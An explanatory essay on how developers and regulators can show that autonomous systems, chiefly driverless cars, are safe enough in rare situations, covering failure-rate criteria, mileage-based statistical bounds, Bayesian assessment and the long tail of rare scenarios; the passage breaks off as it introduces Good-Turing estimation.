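# How to show that an autonomous system is safe enough in rare situations

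## What has to be shown, and what "safe enough" can mean

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, automated aircraft functions and AI agents, act for long stretches without a person directing or supervising each step. Before release, developers have to show that these systems are safe enough for their intended use. For everyday situations, a developer can run the system many times and count how often it goes wrong. Safety in rare situations is harder to show because the developer may see only a few cases before release, or none.

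What would show that a driverless car will respond safely to a police officer waving it through a red light if it has never encountered this before? Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its cars in November 2026 over their response to officers directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The encounter can also vary in many ways. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the car loses sight of the officer, if the person waving is not an officer, or if the detour leads onto a highway the car is not allowed to use.

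### Describing the situation and counting failures

The officer at the red light is a scenario, a described course of events that the system must handle, in which some quantities can vary. Here they include the car's speed, its distance from the officer, the daylight, and how long a passing truck hides the officer. Clothing may belong on the list too. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a system trained on too few people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker in yellow directing traffic, or might not detect a person there at all. A developer who never thought of clothing would leave it out of the description, and no test built on that description would vary it.

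The operational domain (engineers say "operational design domain") is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which a system is approved. For the car, it might be carrying passengers on the surface streets of one city, in any weather except snow. Police direct traffic on those streets, so the officer falls inside the domain whether or not the developer planned for one. In an ordinary car, the driver notices when conditions become unsuitable. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car has to notice this itself and respond acceptably when, say, a sudden change in weather puts it outside its domain.

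Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles, flight hours, completed tasks, or encounters with one scenario. The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated severity per unit of exposure. The severity must be stated because rates differ greatly from one severity to another. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) treat deaths, crashes and disengagements (occasions when control passes back to a human driver) as separate kinds of failure. They cite about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States in 2013. Disengagements are far more common and therefore easier to count, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety, partly because this would reward developers for reducing disengagements without improving the car.

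Driving on while the officer holds up a hand is clearly a failure. Sitting still at the red light while the officer waves the car on is less clearly one, since nobody gets hit, but a stationary car can block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports, later 74, from San Francisco's emergency services that robotaxis had interfered with their work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person, so a developer who counts only injuries would record no failures. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is stricter. It has told developers to fix such encounters and notes that human drivers who get in the way of responders face fines and even jail.

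### Two questions inside one failure rate

The conditional failure probability is the chance that the system fails, given that a particular scenario has arisen. If the car meets 200 officers and mishandles 10 of the encounters, the estimate is 5%. This is a different quantity from the failure rate per mile, and the link between them is simple. Divide all driving into scenarios that do not overlap. If scenario $i$ arises $f_i$ times per mile and the system fails in it with probability $p_i$, the overall failure rate is

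$$R = \sum_i f_i \, p_i .$$

We therefore need to know how often the car will meet an officer and how often it fails when it does. A mileage record gives only the product of these two rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one car meets an officer every 100,000 miles and fails 5% of the time, while another meets one every 1,000 miles and fails 0.05% of the time. Both fail once per 2 million miles. If a power cut then knocks out the traffic lights and both cars meet an officer every 10 miles for one evening, the first car fails every 200 miles and the second every 20,000.

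*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) splits the probability of harm more finely, into how often the vehicle behaves hazardously, how long it operates where that behaviour could hurt someone, and the chance that someone or something can still control the event. A car that misreads a wave does no damage at an empty junction, and if there is cross traffic, other drivers may still brake in time. In the two-way split used here, how often places where someone could be hurt come up is part of the scenario's frequency, and the rest is part of the conditional failure probability.

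The split is useful because the two quantities can be estimated from different data. How often a car meets police directing traffic by hand depends mostly on the city, so a developer could estimate it from human-driven cars before building anything (though a car that avoids streets near stadiums will meet fewer officers). The conditional failure probability depends on the version of the car's software, so after an update the developer has to estimate it again but can keep the old estimate of frequency.

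### Five meanings of "safe enough"

Even someone who knew both quantities exactly would need a standard to judge them by, and that standard cannot be zero risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that some passages in German regulation require authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. They argue that such wording, taken literally, prohibits driverless cars altogether, because some risk always remains. Caution also has drawbacks, since a car that stops for every raised arm will rarely hit an officer but will often block the road. The standards in serious use all tolerate some risk, but they differ in how much they allow and to whom.

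The simplest criterion is a fixed limit. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a target 100 times lower than human drivers' death rate, or about one death per 9 billion miles. For robots that inspect offshore rigs, where less strict requirements may be enough, they use one failure per 10,000 miles. The unit matters as much as the number, because a cap on deaths per year, unlike a cap per mile, becomes stricter with every car that joins the fleet. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria come in several such forms, so an assessor may have to judge the same risk more than once. Some industries set no number and instead require operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", one of the criteria collected in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023).

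The most familiar standard is a lower rate of harm than that of average human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes it as a common approach, usually stated in deaths. It requires a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers to which the fleet is compared, and this benchmark varies greatly by place. According to Waymo's published figures, human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles on the kinds of road its cars use, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. A fleet with a rate of 0.2 would therefore meet the standard in San Francisco but not in Phoenix.

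The average human driver is a rather low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A stricter comparison is with a driver who is sober and watching the road. Waymo uses a model of such a driver, "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. It has not turned the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The comparison therefore works best for individual scenarios, where one can ask whether an attentive driver would have avoided the collision.

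Regulators have moved towards the stricter comparison in their wording, if not in numerical requirements. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 refers to "careful and competent" drivers, and *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is also the legal benchmark for human drivers. The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the regulation as requiring manufacturers to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. The way to measure that driver's safety is less clear. Nolte and colleagues note that an earlier UN rule with a similar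 comparison is compatible with using accident statistics, counts of broken traffic rules, or effects on traffic flow.

A system can meet any of these standards while shifting harm from one group of people to another. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. One reason to reject it is that pedestrians never agreed to accept more risk so that passengers could be safer. But rejecting it would leave total deaths higher, and some of those killed would be pedestrians' own relatives in cars. A rule that no group may end up worse off would block the technology however many lives it saved overall. Koopman and Widen prefer to treat safety as a set of constraints, which can include limits on patterns of harm as well as a limit on total risk.

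The last criterion is absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from carmakers' engineering standards. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", but does not itself set the acceptable level. The UN and EU rules that Nolte and colleagues reviewed use the competent and careful driver as the benchmark, so there the phrase adds little to the previous comparison. It adds more in the United States. Koopman and Widen write that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or defect behind a pattern of losses, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net risk. They cite a driving system that was recalled for rolling through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They argue that even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a machine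 that breaks the law by design. Waymo also says that its crash statistics do not settle what is safe enough.

### Three invented cars

Suppose a regulator sets a fixed limit of 12 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles in one city. Suppose also that the following rates are known exactly, and that each crash injures either people in vehicles or people on foot.

| Per 100 million miles | Injuring people in vehicles | Injuring people on foot | All crashes |
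|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average human drivers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Attentive, sober drivers | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Car A | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Car B | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Car C | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Choosing between cars A and B requires choosing a standard first. Both crash more often than attentive drivers. Car A stays under the fixed limit and crashes half as often as the average driver, but it injures pedestrians twice as often. Car B exceeds the fixed limit, but it crashes less often than the average driver and leaves neither group worse off.

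Car C passes every numerical test. But suppose that it meets a traffic officer once per 100,000 miles, or 1,000 times over the whole distance, and disobeys 250 times. Suppose also that five of its six crashes happen on those occasions. A regulator who looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of losses would find one immediately. The overall rate looks good only because C rarely meets officers. If the one person injured on foot is an officer, and human drivers seriously injure an officer once per billion miles, C is ten times as dangerous to officers as human drivers are. Whether C passes the group test therefore depends on whether anyone thought to count officers as a group.

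### Where the evidence comes from

Developers and regulators use five kinds of evidence, which differ in how they cover a case like the officer directing traffic. Statistics of past operation give the number of failures over miles or hours, from which developers can estimate an upper limit on the true failure rate. In tests on randomly drawn scenarios, a simulator varies details such as the officer's position and the car's speed, and the developer counts failures. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a related procedure, in which Waymo scores new software for collisions and serious injuries in a set of simulated scenarios before deciding on driverless operation. In a staged test, someone in uniform waves a real car through a red light on a closed track. Long-term field studies follow a fleet on public roads for years and compare its crashes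 with a human benchmark. Incident reports describe particular failures on the road, sometimes in scenarios that no developer had written down.

Mileage statistics and field studies measure the combined effect of how often a situation occurs and how often the system fails in it, for the mix of situations the fleet happened to meet. Simulated and staged tests measure how the car responds to an officer, but not how often officers appear, unless the developer has sampled scenarios at their real frequencies. An incident report proves that a failure is possible, but you can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many officers the cars obeyed.

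A developer therefore often takes the frequency from one source and the conditional failure probability from another, and multiplies them. The product is valid only if both describe the same scenario. If the road data count every officer at a junction, but the tests include only officers in full view, the result leaves out failures when a truck hides the officer.

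## What a record of operation without failure can prove

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has driven 100 million miles without a death. Its true death rate may be close to zero, or it may be much higher and the fleet has been lucky. A clean record can therefore only put an upper limit on the rate, and more miles without a death lower that limit.

### From clean miles to a bound

Let $p$ be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. Assume for now that $p$ is the same in every mile, and that a failure in one mile makes failure in another neither more nor less likely. A car then gets through one mile safely with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ miles with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely such a run becomes. At some value of $p$ a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, and that value is the 95% upper bound. For any confidence level $C$,

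$$C = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

When $p$ is tiny, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, the 95% upper bound is about $3/n$. For 100 million miles without a death, the bound is about 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 1.09.

The shortcut works for any kind of exposure. If a car correctly handles 300 out of 300 encounters with traffic officers, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failing in such an encounter is about 1%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) traces the same formula to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which uses it to set the distance after which a developer may stop test driving.

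The 95% confidence level means that a fleet with a rate above the bound would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. The chance that this fleet's rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the fleet drove any miles.

### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a developer would need to support three different claims about deaths. The easiest to support is that the cars are no worse than human drivers, based on a record with no deaths. At 95% confidence, this requires $n = 3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the requirement to 64 million miles.

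Real cars will sometimes kill people, so a developer may want to estimate the rate of deaths and not just bound it. If the fleet has $x$ deaths, chance alone makes that count vary by about $\sqrt{x}$, so a 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{x}$ on either side, or $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a fraction of the count. That fraction falls to 20% at $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would reach that count after 8.8 billion miles.

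The hardest claim is that the cars are better than human drivers. Let $H$ be the human rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's true rate. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of declaring the cars better when they are not, and an 80% chance of succeeding when they really are better (statisticians call this 80% power). Kalra and Paddock's formula is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2 ,$$

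where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fleet that is 20% safer, $\lambda$ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and $n$ is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would kill about 124 people and the fleet about 99. With only 5 billion miles, the fleet would have an even chance of passing.

Less severe outcomes need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

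| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than human, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock considered a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release.

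The 500-year figure is based on a fleet of 100 cars. Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, criticized that choice on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator that waits for 100,000 cars to finish the test has already allowed mass operation. Strigini seems right to me about approval, but Jones's calculation matters for what a regulator can learn afterwards. Even Waymo's driverless fleet, now far larger than 100 cars, has no statistically significant result on deaths.

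The human benchmark is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as exact, although it is the rate for 2013 alone, and the rate in 1994 was 1.73. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US figure at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, with no improvement. Against a benchmark of 1.4, a developer would need 214 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. The benchmark also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the required mileage. A comparison of two estimated rates that accounted for all this uncertainty would require even more miles.

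### How much safer the cars are

The 11 billion miles apply to a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers. If the fleet is safer by a fraction $A$, its rate is $(1-A)H$, and the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2}\cdot\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{H} .$$

Because the formula divides by $A^2$, proving a small improvement takes an enormous number of miles. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion. Large improvements take far fewer miles, but the formula is unreliable for them because it uses a normal approximation, which is reasonable for dozens of deaths but not for one or two. With $A = 80\%$ it gives 177 million miles, over which a fleet no safer than human drivers would expect only 1.9 deaths. Such a fleet would have a 15% chance of no deaths at all, so even a perfect record could not meet the 5% significance limit.

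An exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If a fleet expects $m$ deaths over some distance, the chance of at most $c$ deaths is

$$P(X \le c) = e^{-m}\sum_{j=0}^{c}\frac{m^j}{j!} .$$

Suppose the developer will declare the cars safer than human drivers if the fleet has no deaths. A fleet at the human rate must pass this test at most 5% of the time, so $e^{-m}=0.05$, where $m$ is the number of deaths expected at that rate. This gives $m = 3.0$, or 275 million miles. A fleet that is 80% safer would average 0.6 deaths over that distance and pass with probability $e^{-0.6}$, or 55%. That is too low, so the developer has to allow a death and drive further. With one death allowed, $e^{-m}(1+m)=0.05$ gives $m = 4.74$. With two, $e^{-m}(1+m+m^2/2)=0.05$ gives $m = 6.30$.

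| Deaths allowed | Miles | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected if 80% safer | Chance that the safer fleet passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 275 million | 3.00 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 4.74 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 6.30 | 1.26 | 87% |

The shortest test with at least 80% power is therefore about 580 million miles, and the fleet passes if it has at most two deaths. This is about a twentieth of the distance needed to detect a 20% improvement. For a fleet that is 50% safer, the shortest test is about 1.8 billion miles, with up to 12 deaths allowed. So whether mileage can show that driverless cars save lives depends heavily on how many lives they save, which nobody knows when planning the test.

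The developer also has to fix the distance in advance. Suppose the developer plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one person dies, so the developer continues to 435 million miles, with one death allowed. A fleet no safer than human drivers then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer is willing to extend once more, to 578 million miles with two deaths allowed, the chance rises to 9.4%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns against such extensions for this reason.

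### Software too reliable to test

The argument is older than driverless cars. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in civil aircraft. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation the paper cites. By the $3/n$ rule, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show that the requirement was met, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

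Even with many copies of a system running at once, a test can still take too long to reveal a rare failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The system's mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Testing is faster for systems that act rarely and that a computer can test quickly. If a system with the same mean time to failure receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, one computer would take 1.3 years on average to produce a failure. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

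Developers would struggle to reach the required reliability by fixing each fault as it appears, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those left behind are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

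Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions ran on a million test cases, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if failures were independent. Developers also can't establish independence by testing the versions together. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

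Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. They used Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and revises it in light of the evidence (giving the posterior). Take an observer who begins with no preference for any rate. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

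$$\int_0^\infty t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

When $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have the same chance of running for another billion hours, it would already need to have run for a billion hours without failure.

A short test also adds little to a more optimistic observer's confidence. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing without failure. In one of their examples the observer had to put that chance at 45.8% before the test, and in another at 49.9%.

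In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic message of their earlier work but rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. By then, cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubts become whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results catches every failure.

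### Starting from a belief

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developer already has some evidence of its safety from simulations, checks of the emergency braking, and the behavior of earlier models. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how odd it is to assume complete ignorance instead. An observer who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely needs almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to become 95% sure that the cars match human drivers. But before the first mile, that observer puts the odds against the cars being that safe at about 92 million to one.

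A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates, and no engineer has evidence for that much detail. When there are few or no failures, invented details can strongly affect the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids inventing them. The assessor states only a partial belief and, of all the complete priors that fit it, uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after updating on the operating record.

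In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the developer aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, which means a rate $\epsilon$ of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor is 90% confident that the cars have reached this goal. The assessor is also certain that the rate is no lower than one death per $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. The assessor tests the claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, with a rate of at most $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile.

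To find the least favourable prior, imagine a sceptic who may place the probability anywhere that the stated belief allows. The sceptic wants a clean record to count as little as possible in the cars' favour. So the 90% goes on the worst rate that still meets the goal, $\epsilon$ itself, where a clean record is least likely. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is as easy as possible. With $\theta$ for the initial confidence, the odds in favour of the claim after $n$ clean miles are

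$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^n \approx \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\epsilon)n} .$$

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the odds have to increase by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, needs a factor of 171 and therefore 476 million miles. Someone who starts with even odds needs 273 million, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs none, so the required mileage depends heavily on the initial belief.

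Suppose somebody dies. The sceptic can rearrange the prior and put the 90% at the lowest possible rate, one death per $10^{15}$ miles. A death is about 11 million times more likely at the human rate than at this one, so it shifts the odds against the cars by that factor. To bring the odds back to 19 to 1, the miles without a death have to multiply them by about 23 million. Since $\ln(2.3\times10^7)\approx 17$, the fleet needs $17/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 1.6 billion miles in total, instead of 69 million.

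Zhao and colleagues report the same effect for a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. After one death, their method requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an observer who starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely. With 43 deaths and a claim of 8.72 per billion, the method requires 79 billion miles, about 12 times as many as that observer needs.

These penalties depend heavily on the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. If this floor were one death per 100 billion miles in the first example, instead of one per $10^{15}$, the total after one death would be about 710 million miles, less than half the original figure. The floor hardly matters while the record is clean, but it becomes one of the most important numbers after a death. The total also applies only if the developer treats the death as bad luck and doesn't change the car. Zhao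 and colleagues noted in their earlier paper on road testing that a redesign could make the old data obsolete.

Strong claims remain hard to prove even without a death. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the rate is below the developer's goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about how far below it the rate might be. The assessor's initial 90% confidence also needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, together with the record of similar systems. But that record would need to include many successes. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the probability of another success as $(n+1)/(n+2)$ for an observer who at first knew nothing about how well a development method works and has then seen it succeed $n$ times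 out of $n$. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, each of them a system that has proved extremely reliable in long use. Strigini concluded in 2025 that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it.

### Failures that cluster and rates that change

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. But cars in a fleet run the same software, so one fault could cause several fatal crashes on the same stormy night. Suppose that fatal failures always come in independent bursts of five. A clean record then bounds the rate of bursts at $3/n$, so the bound on the rate of failures is $15/n$. To show that it matches the human rate, the fleet would need about 1.4 billion clean miles instead of 275 million.

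In the most extreme case of dependence between tests, more testing adds nothing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two quantities, the overall chance of failure and the chance that one failure follows another. If every test has the same result as the one before, the system either passes them all or fails them all. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there were ten or ten billion. Something similar can happen in practice if all the tests are too easy, or if the testers' equipment misses failures.

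This extreme case matters even if the assessor does not believe in it. Salako and Zhao apply the conservative method to an assessor who thinks only that the tests might be positively dependent. As clean tests accumulate, confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because even a very good system should fail eventually, and a clean record that keeps growing starts to look more like a sign of faulty testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports the same pattern for driverless cars. It also reports that a few isolated failures can, in the long run, leave the assessor more confident than none would, since a failure followed by millions of good miles rules out the extreme case.

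The decline is slow if the system is very safe, but a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can limit confidence well before the decline becomes large. For a system that might be entirely free of faults, Salako and Zhao derive a ceiling on confidence of almost exactly $\theta/(\theta+\phi)$, where $\theta$ is the initial confidence that it has no faults and $\phi$ is the probability of positive dependence between tests. If $\theta$ is 90% and $\phi$ is 5%, the ceiling is 94.7%. An assessor who starts with these values could never reach 95% confidence by counting failure-free tests, and would do better to check directly whether the tests were realistic and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

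The assumption of a constant rate also fails in practice. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives software updates and changing surroundings as reasons. Zhao and colleagues defend a constant rate as a first approximation for cars whose separate safety system stays the same while the rest of the software changes, but they treat a major update as a different problem.

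For the miles already driven, a varying rate does surprisingly little harm. If mile $i$ has failure probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance of a clean record is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \approx e^{-\sum p_i} .$$

The $3/n$ bound depends only on the sum of the failure probabilities, so it still holds for their average when the probability of failure varies from mile to mile. It may not hold for miles driven in other conditions. A bound from 275 million miles in Phoenix covers the mix of roads, weather and traffic that the cars met there, and a developer who wants to use it in a snowy city needs separate evidence that the cars fail no more often in snow.

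## Why experience of common situations says little about rare ones

A bound from miles without a failure applies to the average failure rate over everything the fleet met in those miles, and common situations dominate that average. The rate is $R = \sum_i f_i \, p_i$, where $f_i$ is how often scenario $i$ arises per mile and $p_i$ is the probability of failure when it does. In $n$ miles, a fleet meets scenario $i$ about $nf_i$ times. If it handles all of those encounters correctly, the $3/n$ rule, applied to encounters instead of miles, gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/(nf_i)$ on $p_i$. This bound is a thousand times weaker for a scenario that arises a thousand times less often.

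By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver either in the car or remote. The table shows what a developer could conclude from that distance about five scenarios if the cars had never failed in any of them.

| Scenario arises once per | Expected encounters | Chance of never meeting it | 95% upper bound on the conditional failure probability |
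|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1,000 miles | 271,300 | none | 0.001% |
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | none | 0.1% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | almost none | 10.5% |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | 7% | 63%, after three encounters |
| 1 billion miles | 0.27 | 76% | 95%, after one encounter |

### One rare scenario

A fleet that has driven 1 million miles has about a 90% chance ($e^{-0.1}$) of never having met a scenario that arises, on average, once in 10 million miles. If the car killed someone every time it met that scenario, the scenario alone would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers, and the developer would probably have seen no sign of the problem.

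To show that the car fails in fewer than 10% of these encounters, the developer needs 29 without a failure, because a car that failed 10% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of that ($0.9^{29}$). Getting 29 encounters takes about 290 million miles on average, but they arrive at random, so a developer who wants to be 95% sure of getting that many should plan for about 380 million. If the test plan allows for one failure, the developer needs 46 encounters. A 10% failure rate is still not very good, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 encounters without a failure, or about 3 billion miles.

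Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would need about 17 months to cover 290 million miles. The result would hold only if no software update during those months changed how the car handles the scenario.

The developer can instead create the scenario on purpose. Twenty-nine direct trials give the same bound as 290 million miles, provided they vary as real encounters do. If the trials all repeat an easy version, they show only that the car can handle that version.

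### A thousand rare scenarios

A scenario that arises once in a billion miles adds at most one failure per billion miles to the overall rate, even if the car always fails in it. Developers could ignore such scenarios if there were only a few, but there may be a great many.

If a fleet of autonomous cars fails in 1,000 kinds of rare scenario, and each kind arises on average once in 100 million miles, the fleet fails once every 100,000 miles. Suppose engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears. After 100 million miles, each kind has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of not having appeared. About 370 kinds therefore remain, and the fleet fails once every 270,000 miles, which is only 2.7 times safer after about 630 perfect repairs. To have a 95% chance of encountering all 1,000 kinds, the fleet would have to drive about 990 million miles.

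Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gave a starker pair of examples in a talk at a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018). Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both cars then drive a billion test miles. The first meets each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. The second meets only 1% of its kinds, so after its engineers fix those, it still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

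Real surprises differ in frequency, but the calculation extends to them easily. With perfect repairs, the expected rate of surprises after $n$ miles is

$$\sum_i f_i\, e^{-nf_i} .$$

The fleet has already met nearly all the kinds that arise much more often than once in $n$ miles, and much rarer kinds each add little to the remaining rate. A single kind adds at most $1/(en)$, which happens when it arises once in $n$ miles. So $K$ kinds can leave a rate of at most $K/(en)$, whatever their frequencies. Koopman's conclusion therefore requires $K$ to be very large. He did not measure $K$, and in the talk he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", the term for a world with huge numbers of rare events. He was also careful in his summary in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), writing that such a distribution "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving,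 failing and fixing.

Koopman has since given a reason to expect a large $K$. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* points out that familiar elements can combine into a surprising situation. A car may already recognise pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A hundred familiar elements make 161,700 combinations of three. Most of these require no special behaviour, but nobody has a list of those that do.

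A repair may also fix only part of a problem. Waymo updated its software after its cars drove improperly near stopped school buses, but its co-chief executive said the update was not a total fix because each scenario involving a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). If each repair in the example of 1,000 kinds only halved the chance of failing, 61% of the original failure rate would remain after 100 million miles, instead of 37%.

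### Estimating how often unmet kinds arise

A developer can't list the kinds of situation that the fleet has never met, but can estimate how often they arise. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the record, divided by the total number of situations recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

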